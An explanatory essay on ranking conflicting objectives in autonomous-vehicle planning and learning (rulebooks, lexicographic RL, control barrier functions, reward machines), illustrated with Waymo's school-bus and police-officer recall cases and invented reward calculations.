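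This lets a regulator write a short rulebook for a whole country and leave manufacturers to add to it. But the guarantee only covers rules added at the bottom. If a legislature later creates an important duty, that duty has to rank higher, where it can reverse preferences that manufacturers have already built on.

nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including ones for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. The only priority they regard as settled is that human safety comes first. They think public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should determine the important priorities.

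### How each method can give a bad answer

A weighted sum with fixed weights can make the car too cautious behind a truck that will leave soon and too willing to risk a collision when the truck will stay, because the penalty for waiting grows with the unloading time. For example, a reward function might subtract 0.1 points for each second of delay, 15 for crossing the line and 500 for a collision. If the truck will leave in two minutes, the car loses only 12 points by waiting, so it stays behind the truck even if the street is empty. If unloading takes twenty minutes, it loses 120 points by waiting. It then passes whenever 15 + 500p is less than 120, where p is the probability of a collision, such as with an oncoming cyclist, so it accepts a risk of up to 21 per cent.

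A strict lexicographic order with collision risk at the top prevents that trade, but it lets a tiny reduction in risk outweigh any delay. If passing on an empty street carries a collision risk of one in ten million and waiting one in twenty million, the car waits, whether the truck will be there for a minute or all day. If the chance of being hit from behind made waiting slightly riskier than passing, the car would go at once. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to learning with strict priorities. They warn that a car may give up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still.

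A rulebook has the same weakness wherever one rule ranks above another. Censi and colleagues point out that a rulebook that ranks all its rules one above another gives exactly the lexicographic order. Giving all the rules the same rank and merging them with weights instead produces a weighted sum. The advantage of a rulebook is that the designer can choose between ranking and weighting for each pair of rules, though the designer may choose badly.

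In the table's ranking, for example, blockage ranks above clearance, so passing through any gap that avoids contact ranks above staying behind the truck, even if the car passes 5 centimetres from a cyclist. A planner that looks far enough ahead would let the cyclist go by and then pass wide. One that looks only five seconds ahead has to choose between staying blocked and squeezing through, so it squeezes through. Moving clearance above blockage fixes this, but it reverses an earlier priority, so it isn't one of the three permitted operations. It also brings back the problem of small differences, because a car that can leave only 99 centimetres of the required metre will wait indefinitely.

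Rankings can also include ethical choices that people might dispute. In another of the nuTonomy tests, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead and move slowly towards the car, which is travelling at 9.5 metres a second and cannot stop in time. When all collisions count alike, the planner swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. When collisions that are the car's own fault rank above those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way there. The second ranking keeps the car from being at fault but results in a harder impact, and a passenger might well prefer the opposite.

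### Thresholds and tolerances

The usual reply to the objection about tiny risks is to ignore differences that are too small to matter. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, does this with a threshold for each rule. The original rulebook scores outcomes that have already happened, but a car behind a truck has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore scores a planned trajectory τ by

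r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here r_τ is the trajectory's uncertain violation score, ρ is a measure that turns this uncertainty into one number, and γ is the threshold. The measure can be the average, the worst case, a percentile, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of one in a million for the collision rule, waiting behind the truck and passing on the empty street both score zero, so the blockage rule breaks the tie in favour of passing.

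Wongpiromsarn shows that the choice of measure can change the result. In the example, a car is travelling at 15 metres a second, and there are pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone enters the road, whatever the car does. If the car slows down, some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

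| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Average score | Worst-case score | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Compared with keeping going, slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe, so it is worse on average but better in the worst case. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.1 per cent, keeping going is best, since it breaks no other rule. Otherwise, the car should move sideways if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of one metre, and brake if it doesn't. Slowing gently can be best if the worst-case threshold is between 175 and 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every setting, and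 notes that people also disagree about the best way to drive.

Thresholds make rulebooks usable, but the ignored risks add up. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-million risk of collision, and a fleet passes 10,000 parked trucks a day, each time at a risk just below that. Every pass counts as perfectly safe, but the fleet has a collision about every hundred days. If the risk is just above the threshold, the car stays behind the truck for as long as the truck is parked there.

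Some methods instead treat two options as tied if their scores are within a set tolerance. This can make preferences circular. For example, three manoeuvres might have collision risks of 1.8, 0.9 and 0 in a million, with the riskiest being the fastest and the safest the slowest. With a tolerance of one in a million, the first ties with the second on risk and wins on speed, and the second beats the third in the same way. But the third beats the first, because their risks differ by 1.8 in a million, which exceeds the tolerance. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds cannot produce such a circle, because they change each option's score before any comparison, and the result is still an ordinary rulebook.

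### Planning with ranked rules

Once outcomes are ranked, the car must still find a good trajectory among the countless ones it could drive. Minimum-violation planning searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules least when none can satisfy them all. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) defines this as satisfying the most important parts of a specification written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "always stay in the lane". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version in which every rule carries a penalty and the planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty.

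Early planners of this kind worked on a simplified map of discrete states. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) extends the idea to continuous motion by sampling possible movements and building up a set of trajectories. Among the trajectories that reach the goal, the algorithm picks the least unsafe, using an ordinary cost function to break ties. Waiting behind the truck doesn't reach the goal, so the car passes if it can find any way to do so, even if it has to cross the line.

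Control barrier functions keep a car within a rule from moment to moment. The designer writes a function b that is zero or more when the car obeys the rule, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the required clearance. The controller may then only choose actions for which

db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0

where α is zero at b = 0 and increases with b. If α(b) equals b per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may close the distance at up to 10 metres a second, and a car with 1 metre to spare at only 1 metre a second. It can approach the limit but never cross it. Steering and throttle affect distance only indirectly, through acceleration, so practical versions repeat this construction for the higher derivatives.

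*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combines these constraints with ranked rules. The controller first tries to obey every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-priority group and tries again, working upwards through combinations of groups until it finds a feasible trajectory. It still adds a penalty for breaking a relaxed rule. Each small optimisation usually takes less than a hundredth of a second.

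Xiao and colleagues simulated a scene close to the truck example, with a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and two pedestrians, one of whom had just got out of the parked vehicle. The controller could not satisfy every rule, so it relaxed the minimum speed limit, which had the lowest priority. The car then stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking, but they note that it may not be desirable. They next overrode the ranking by hand, relaxing lane keeping and comfort as well, and the car drove around the parked vehicle, crossing the lane boundary slightly. By their own definition the new trajectory was worse, because it broke the lane-keeping rule, which they had ranked above speed.

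Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade a recorded drive, which fails if the controller can find a better one. Tiny differences are a problem here too, since even a slightly better alternative is enough to fail the drive. For such cases, they suggest a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

### Learning with ranked objectives

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a single number, so designers tend to combine objectives in a weighted sum, which obscures their priorities. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the car learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. It discards the actions that do badly on the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among the rest. Abouelazm and colleagues cite a 2021 system by Deshpande and colleagues that trains one network for each objective and filters actions in this way. They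 object that sequential filtering is error-prone and cannot handle objectives with no ranking between them.

Their own method extends the filtering to pre-orders. In the main experiment, safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) ranks first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. One network processes the camera and lidar data, and a separate output for each objective predicts the distribution of returns for every action. The predictions are quantiles, such as the return that the action will exceed nine times out of ten.

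To compare actions on one objective, the method puts their returns on a common scale and builds an ideal from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is the negative of its average distance from this ideal. Suppose action A has the values −1, 0 and 1 at three quantiles, and action B has −0.5, 0 and 0.4. The ideal is −0.5, 0 and 1. A's average distance from the ideal is 0.17 and B's is 0.20, so A is slightly better. But with a tolerance of 0.2, the two count as tied, and the next objective down decides between them.

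The algorithm works down the hierarchy, and at each level it drops the actions that a surviving action clearly beats. This avoids the circle described earlier. At the risk level, the safest of the three manoeuvres eliminates the riskiest, and at the progress level the middle one beats the safest. Abouelazm and colleagues state that at least one action always survives. During training, the network also considers only actions that passed the more important levels when it estimates the future value of an objective, so its estimates don't include progress that the car could make only by driving dangerously.

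They tested the method in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The cars trained with randomly placed vehicles and obstacles, then drove at one T-junction and two four-way intersections that were not used in training. Each method was trained three times, always for the same number of steps, and each trained car was tested three times. Two baselines used a weighted sum of the same objectives: a standard network that predicts quantiles, and an ensemble with as many outputs as the new method. A third baseline had one output for each objective but averaged the outputs to choose an action. The table gives the percentage of test drives that succeeded and, after the slash, the percentage that ended in a collision.

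| Method | Half traffic | Three-quarter traffic | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 / 24.8 | 51.3 / 47.2 | 43.4 / 53.8 |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70.4 / 27.2 | 53.2 / 45.1 | 49.8 / 48.5 |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 59.4 / 40.3 | 37.4 / 61.7 | 39.1 / 60.4 |
| Ranked objectives | 81.6 / 17.5 | 67.9 / 31.4 | 63.7 / 35.3 |

Ranking helped at every traffic level, and the gain over the standard weighted sum was largest in dense traffic. Separate outputs did not help on their own, since the version that averaged them did worst. But a car that collides at between one in six and one in three intersections is far too dangerous for a street, so the experiment provides some evidence about how to train research systems and little about safe driving. It also tested only one weighting scheme, which the same research group had designed earlier, and better weights might narrow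 the gap.

Raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut success in full traffic from 63.7 to 45.5 per cent, barely above the rate for the standard weighted sum. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other gave about the same results as the full order, as long as training also used the ranking.

Abouelazm and colleagues call the ranked version in the table their best, but another version had fewer collisions. It used the ranking only to choose actions, not in training, and it collided in 13.6, 27.7 and 33.5 per cent of drives at the three traffic levels. Its success rate was equal or lower because more of its drives ended without the car colliding, leaving the road or arriving, presumably because it never got across. Since the hierarchy puts safety above progress, it would seem to favour this version, and it is odd that Abouelazm and colleagues chose the best one by completed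 trips. The gap in collisions is about 4 percentage points at the two lower traffic levels and 2 at the highest, but the standard deviations across runs are between 2 and 5 points, so chance may explain part of it.

### Learning when a rule has an exception

The hierarchy that worked at these intersections ranks lane keeping above progress, so the car would stay stuck behind the truck unless the difference in lane keeping between waiting and passing fell within the tolerance. The nuTonomy example ranks progress above lane keeping, which gets the car past the truck but could also let it cross a line when it has less reason to.

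In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) change the priorities of traffic rules to suit the situation. Crossing a solid line is generally forbidden in Germany, but they cite a German driving-licence website for an exception when the lane is blocked. They built 1,000 CARLA scenarios in which an object blocks the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route, and used 800 of them for training.

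In the reward design by Bogdoll and colleagues, the car loses points for collisions, for leaving its lane and for leaving the road. Near an obstacle, the collision penalty stays the same and the other two drop to a tenth of their usual size. Bogdoll and colleagues call this structure a rulebook, but the reward is still a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in progress could outweigh a collision.

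The car gets 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lane and 10 for reaching it elsewhere. It loses a point for each metre it drives below 10 km/h or above 50 km/h, so a car that stands still loses nothing. The lane penalty also grows with distance and has its own scaling factor. If that factor were 1, passing an obstacle with 20 metres outside the lane would earn 40 points at the full penalty and 58 under the exception, while waiting would earn 0. Passing would then score higher than waiting even without the exception, and the exception would mostly widen the gap.

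The results fit this reading. Training began with ordinary driving and moved on to blocked lanes after 3,000 of its 40,000 steps. The car failed when it learned to control acceleration and steering directly, and adding the exception to its reward had no clear effect. It did much better when it instead learned to choose short trajectories for a separate controller to follow. This worked with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, even when all penalties stayed at full strength. Adding the exception improved the results further, though the car still didn't complete every scenario. In most failures, it returned to its own lane too early.

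The exception is also broader than the traffic rule it represents. It reduces the penalties for leaving the lane and leaving the road by the same factor, although a blocked lane doesn't justify driving on the sidewalk. A rulebook could treat the two differently by ranking the road boundary above the blockage rule and the lane boundary below it.

The simulator also had the obstacle's position and switched the weights as the car approached, so the car did not have to work out when the exception applied. On a real street, the car would have to tell a double-parked truck from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. If it mistook that vehicle for a double-parked truck, the lower penalty would make it more likely to cross the solid line and drive past the whole queue towards oncoming traffic.

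## A stopped school bus and two duties in conflict

A school bus letting children off can block a lane just as a delivery truck does, but a driver behind it has to wait. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side, and traffic must stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm back in. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where drivers behind it can't see them. A Verge article copied on The Verge Today cites a federal count of 61 people killed by illegal passing between 2000 and 2023, almost half of them pedestrians under 18.

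In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, often after stopping for them first. The company had to explain the behaviour in a public filing, where it described a conflict between two rules. Outsiders rarely get that much detail about a deployed system.

### From one video to two federal investigations

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and continued along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights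 and stop sign were not visible from the car, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. In Austin, Texas, no bus driver had reported a problem, but the Atlanta case prompted the school district to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August.

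Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), which reported 19 violations so far, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, the district's police chief told CNN (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

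Those five violations are weak evidence against the update because Waymo was still installing it in stages. The latest of the 19 violations dates from 14 November, and the last car got the update on 17 November. Stronger evidence comes from a 1 December video that shows a Waymo car passing a bus that had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

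Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. But the violations in Austin continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January. Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

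On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. According to its notice, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo finished the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review. The query was still open in early December 2026.

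The notice gives no total. Reuters repeats the earlier counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but all 25 happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA included them, there must have been at least 26 more after the update for those to be the majority. Austin had recorded only about five of these by mid-January, so the public counts seem to miss a large share of the violations.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This doesn't contradict NHTSA's finding, since most of the later incidents may have happened during the first winter. But the lack of citations doesn't show that the cars no longer pass stopped buses, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

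### What a software recall does

A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is a software update, so Waymo's cars did not have to go back to a workshop. The company had updated all 3,067 cars 23 days before it filed. It owned every one of them, so it had no customers or dealers to notify.

The filing still had a purpose, because a company can otherwise change its software without telling anyone. A recall requires it to describe the defect, identify the affected vehicles and give a remedy. The regulator can later investigate whether that remedy was adequate, which is the basis of the 2026 query. In November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo whether it had a fix and, separately, whether it would file a recall for it. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, on the French-language site EcoloAuto,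 Waymo favours further talks on how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that companies can keep updating.

### The cause that Waymo gave

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's description of the defect. Waymo had designed its system to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This rule makes sense when, for example, a bus needs to turn through the space where the car is standing. But while the car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the system could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

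The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the system began to incorrectly classify its own car as impeding buses that were not trying to move.

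Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule. The filing reports no collisions from this behaviour. (The Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school, is a separate case.)

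The defect doesn't explain all the violations. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September, but Atlanta's count begins in May and Austin's in August. Violations before 22 September must have had another cause, unless the defect appeared earlier than Waymo's first known case. The defect may not explain the Atlanta video either. The filing does not mention the video, and Waymo's statement that the car could not see the signals suggests a perception problem. If there were several causes, fixing one would leave the others in place, which could help explain why violations continued. The update also contained "other enhancements" for school buses, which the filing does not describe.

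### Why a larger penalty is not enough

Two reasonable penalties can together lead a car to pass a stopped school bus illegally. Suppose a reward function subtracts 50 points once for passing a stopped school bus and 1 point for every second the car impedes a priority vehicle. This example is invented and makes no claim about Waymo's code. If the system mistakenly treats waiting at the bus as impeding it, the penalty for waiting grows, as it did with the delivery truck, and after 50 seconds it exceeds the penalty for passing.

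| Reward function | Cost of a 30-second wait | Cost of a 60-second wait | Cost of a 10-minute wait | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing costs 50, impeding 1 per second | 30 | 60 | 600 | 50 |
| Passing costs 500, impeding 1 per second | 30 | 60 | 600 | 500 |
| Passing costs 50, no impeding penalty while the stop arm is out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With the first reward, the car gets more reward by passing the bus at any stop longer than 50 seconds. Multiplying the penalty for passing by ten raises this threshold to 500 seconds. Few school stops last that long, but the car would still pass a bus that broke down with its stop arm out. Violations would be rare enough that a designer might think the problem was solved. In the third row, waiting carries no penalty, so the car stays however long the stop lasts.

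When the car passes the bus depends on how it makes decisions. A planner that waits until the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for passing would go after 50 seconds. A policy trained to maximise its return would go immediately if it predicted a 60-second stop, because waiting first would only add to the penalty for passing. A larger penalty for passing would restrict such a policy's violations to longer stops, but would not delay the violation at a given stop.

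Discounting limits the total penalty for impeding traffic. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, all future impeding penalties together are worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, even if the bus never moves. A penalty of 50 for passing the bus then fails to keep the car waiting only at stops longer than about 69 seconds, and any penalty above 100 works however long the stop lasts. But designers usually choose the discount factor to help the learning algorithm. If someone later raised it to 0.999 so that the car planned further ahead, the limit would rise to 1,000 points, and a passing penalty of 500 that had worked before would fail at long stops.

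If a designer instead penalised each second spent passing, so that both penalties grew with time, the incentive would be worse, because the reward would favour passing quickly just where a child might step out. At 10 points a second, a car that passes a 12-metre bus at 2 metres a second loses 60 points, while one that passes at 6 metres a second loses 20.

In the same example, a change in prediction can alter the car's behavior even when no weight has changed. Suppose the system multiplies the impeding penalty by the estimated probability that the bus wants to move. At 2 per cent, the penalty for a 60-second wait is 1.2 points, and the car stays. If new prediction software puts the probability at 90 per cent, the penalty for the same wait is 54 points, and the car passes. An engineer who checked only the reward function for changes would find none. The two rules were already in conflict before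 the update, but the low probability kept the impeding penalty too small to make the car pass.

### Switching a rule off or ranking it lower

According to the filing, the updated system no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo may have switched off the rule about impeding other vehicles whenever the bus is signalling, as in the third row of the table, or it may have ranked that rule below the duty to stop. It isn't clear from the filing which change Waymo made, and the two would lead to different behaviour.

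For example, a fire engine might come up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. If the rule against impeding ranks below the duty to stop, the car still has a reason to pull over to the kerb and let the fire engine through, provided it doesn't pass the bus. It would have no reason to move if the rule were switched off.

Switching off one rule also leaves in place any other penalty that grows with time. If the invented reward took off 0.1 points a second for delaying the passenger, that alone would outweigh the 50-point penalty after 500 seconds. Ranking the duty to stop above everything except avoiding a collision deals with all such penalties at once. But a car behind a broken-down bus would then wait indefinitely, so the designer needs to give a person some way to release it.

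### The car that asked for help

Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, and in one case this process failed. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

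The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle overtook the car and drove past the bus. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed the car past the bus. No one was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The filing's explanation doesn't seem to fit this case. The car stopped, asked the right question and acted on the answer it received. A penalty of five million points for passing a signalling bus would have made no difference if the system accepted that the bus was not signalling. Any conditional rule, whether a penalty or a hard constraint, can fail if the system misjudges whether the condition holds.

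Designers could require the car to stay put unless its own cameras and the assistant both indicate that the signals are off. That would prevent some illegal passes, but the car would get stuck whenever its camera system misidentified something else as a flashing red light. NHTSA had asked 40 days earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what part remote assistants played in these decisions and what criteria they or the car used to decide that it could pass a stopped bus.

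Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Ekbatani reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in the Austin district, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district put cameras on its 519 buses. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of these, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic, so the totals don't show whether they pass buses illegally more or less often than human drivers do. Because illegal passes are so common, anyone who trains a policy on recordings of ordinary driving near school buses has to remove many of them first.

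### One signal, different laws

Wilkins writes that passing a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out is a serious offence in all 50 states. That is right for a driver behind the bus on an ordinary two-lane street, but state laws differ on oncoming traffic. Under the Texas Transportation Code, oncoming drivers may continue only if a barrier or similar physical separation divides the road. East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no median, and a turn lane doesn't count as a separation, so the Waymo car had to stay where it was.

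California's Vehicle Code exempts oncoming drivers from stopping for a school bus on any road with at least two lanes in each direction, even without a median, so the same manoeuvre would have been legal in San Francisco on a street laid out like East Oltorf. New York is stricter than Texas and requires oncoming drivers to stop even on the far side of a divided highway.

A company could avoid the differences between state laws by making its cars stop for every signalling bus, as New York requires. But on a wide Californian road, a car that stops in a lane where other drivers may legally keep going risks being hit from behind. If the company follows each state's law instead, the penalty for passing has to depend on the state, the number of lanes and the kind of median, and a map error can turn it on or off in the wrong place. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by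 location and, if so, why.

In most states, a school bus flashes amber lights before it stops, and drivers who see them should generally prepare to stop but don't yet have to. A reward that penalises only passing on red gives the car a reason to speed up on amber, because getting past in time avoids the whole wait. The designer therefore has to score the approach as well as the pass. NHTSA's definition of the behaviour it is investigating covers this, since it includes passing a bus that is preparing to load or has begun to extend its stop arm.

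### Why tests before release can miss the problem

Austin recorded its 19 violations over about 12 weeks, during which Waymo's whole fleet drove roughly 25 million miles. Most of those miles were in other cities and most involved no school bus, so total mileage is a poor measure of how well the cars handle stopped buses. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus, but no answer is public.

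In December, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Two Waymo cars practised there for four hours, Ekbatani reports, and the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards. A test that short can only reveal common failures, so the later violations were to be expected. If a car wrongly passed one bus in a thousand, a test with 200 encounters would show no violation 82 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or one every 4.8 seconds for four hours.

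A car park also lacks much of what was present on East Oltorf Street, including the human drivers who went past and, presumably, the assistant who gave the wrong answer. It can help with recognising the signals, which differ between buses. In reply to safety concerns raised at a Senate hearing, Peña said Waymo was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, according to The Verge Today.

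Simulation can supply thousands of encounters cheaply, and engineers can replay recorded ones with every new release. They would have to do so even when the school bus rules hadn't changed, because the August release caused its defect by changing predictions. Replays are limited, though, because the recorded bus and children do what they did on the day, even if the new software makes the car drive somewhere else.

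## Intersections run by a police officer or left without signals

A police officer's order to stop remains in force after the gesture ends. The officer may raise a hand for a second, turn to face another street and expect the driver to stay put until the next signal, whereas a school bus keeps its stop arm out for as long as traffic has to wait. A car that acts only on what it can see at the moment has no signal to follow once the officer's hand is down or a truck blocks the view.

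The law settles which instruction wins. Texas requires drivers to obey traffic lights, signs and markings unless a police officer directs them otherwise. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, also puts an officer's instructions above all three, and it puts traffic lights above signs that assign right of way. A driver therefore goes through a red light if an officer waves her on, and ignores a yield sign if the light beside it is green. (A green light doesn't cancel every sign. A ban on left turns still applies.)

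A designer could easily copy this order of priority into a rulebook, but it only helps while the system detects that an instruction is in force. That is harder with an officer's signal because, unlike a traffic light, it does not stay visible.

### The crash of 8 May 2026

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over the way its cars respond to people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which an officer was "temporarily obstructed". According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled a robotaxi to stop at an intersection on 8 May, and it stopped. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out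 from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event, though the public version omits the day. At 10:01 one morning in May, a Waymo car heading west in Austin came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. At the same time, an officer directed a southbound passenger car into the intersection. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the two cars' front corners hit each other. The report lists the Waymo car's speed as 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both vehicles.

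The crash report doesn't mention any signal to the Waymo car itself, so, going by the report alone, the car might have stopped for the cross traffic and set off when it ended, without understanding any order from the officers. According to AutoSpies's summary, the recall filing adds that an officer had told the car to stop.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The school-bus fix had taken less than two months from the first known case to the last car updated. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. AutoSpies attributes the timing of the filing partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

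### Why the present scene is not enough

A reward function R(s, a, s′) can only use what the designer has included in the situation s. Suppose s contains only the road, the vehicles and their speeds, the lights, and any officer currently in view. An officer raises her palm to stop a car, and then a truck hides her. If she had waved the car on instead, s would be the same once the truck hid her. Every possible reward function therefore gives driving on the same reward in both cases, although the car should wait in the first and go in the second.

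The size of the error depends on how rare officers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 500 points for entering against an officer's order and 1 point for each second the car stands still when free to go. A truck crosses in front of the car and hides part of the intersection. Perhaps one in 1,000 moments that look like this involves a hidden officer who has told the car to stop. For a system without memory, the expected penalty for going is half a point, which is less than the penalty for waiting another second, so the car goes. A system that remembers the officer's palm from a second ago might put the chance that the order still stands at 99 per cent. With the same weights, its expected penalty for going is 495 points.

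If the system has no memory, a designer could raise the penalty to 5,000 points. The expected penalty for going would then be 5 points, and the car would wait three seconds for the truck to pass. But it would wait at every intersection where a truck blocks the view, and 999 times out of 1,000 there would be no officer behind the truck.

### A reward with two states

Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith introduced the reward machine for such cases in 2018. It consists of a few states and a list of events that move the machine from one state to another. The reward then depends on the machine's state as well as on the scene. Two states are enough to start with for an intersection run by an officer.

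| State | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Officer signals the car to stop | 0 | Held |
| Released | Car stands still although it could go | −1 per second | Released |
| Held | Car waits | 0 | Held |
| Held | Truck hides the officer | 0 | Held |
| Held | Officer waves the car on | 0 | Released |
| Held | Car enters the intersection | −500 | Held |

When a truck hides the officer, the machine remains in the same state, so the order to stay holds until the officer releases the car. As in the school-bus example, waiting carries no penalty while the order is in force.

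In symbols, the reward becomes R(s, u, a, s′), where u is either held or released, and each event e updates it by a fixed rule u′ = δ(u, e). If the designer treats the pair (s, u) as the situation, the reward again depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation, as standard learning algorithms require. Toro Icarte and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can reuse each recorded moment for every state of the machine by calculating what the reward would have been in that state. This is useful here because a car rarely receives orders from police officers.

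The policy needs a memory as well. In training, the simulator controls the officer, so it can calculate the reward correctly even while a truck hides her, but the finished policy has only its sensors. If its network receives the last five seconds of sensor data and the truck blocks the view for six, the officer's raised palm is no longer in the input, however well the reward was designed. A recurrent network, which passes a summary of the past from each step to the next, can keep the signal for longer, but only if it learns to do so in training. In a system with a planner, engineers can run the machine in the car and use it to restrict the paths the planner may choose.

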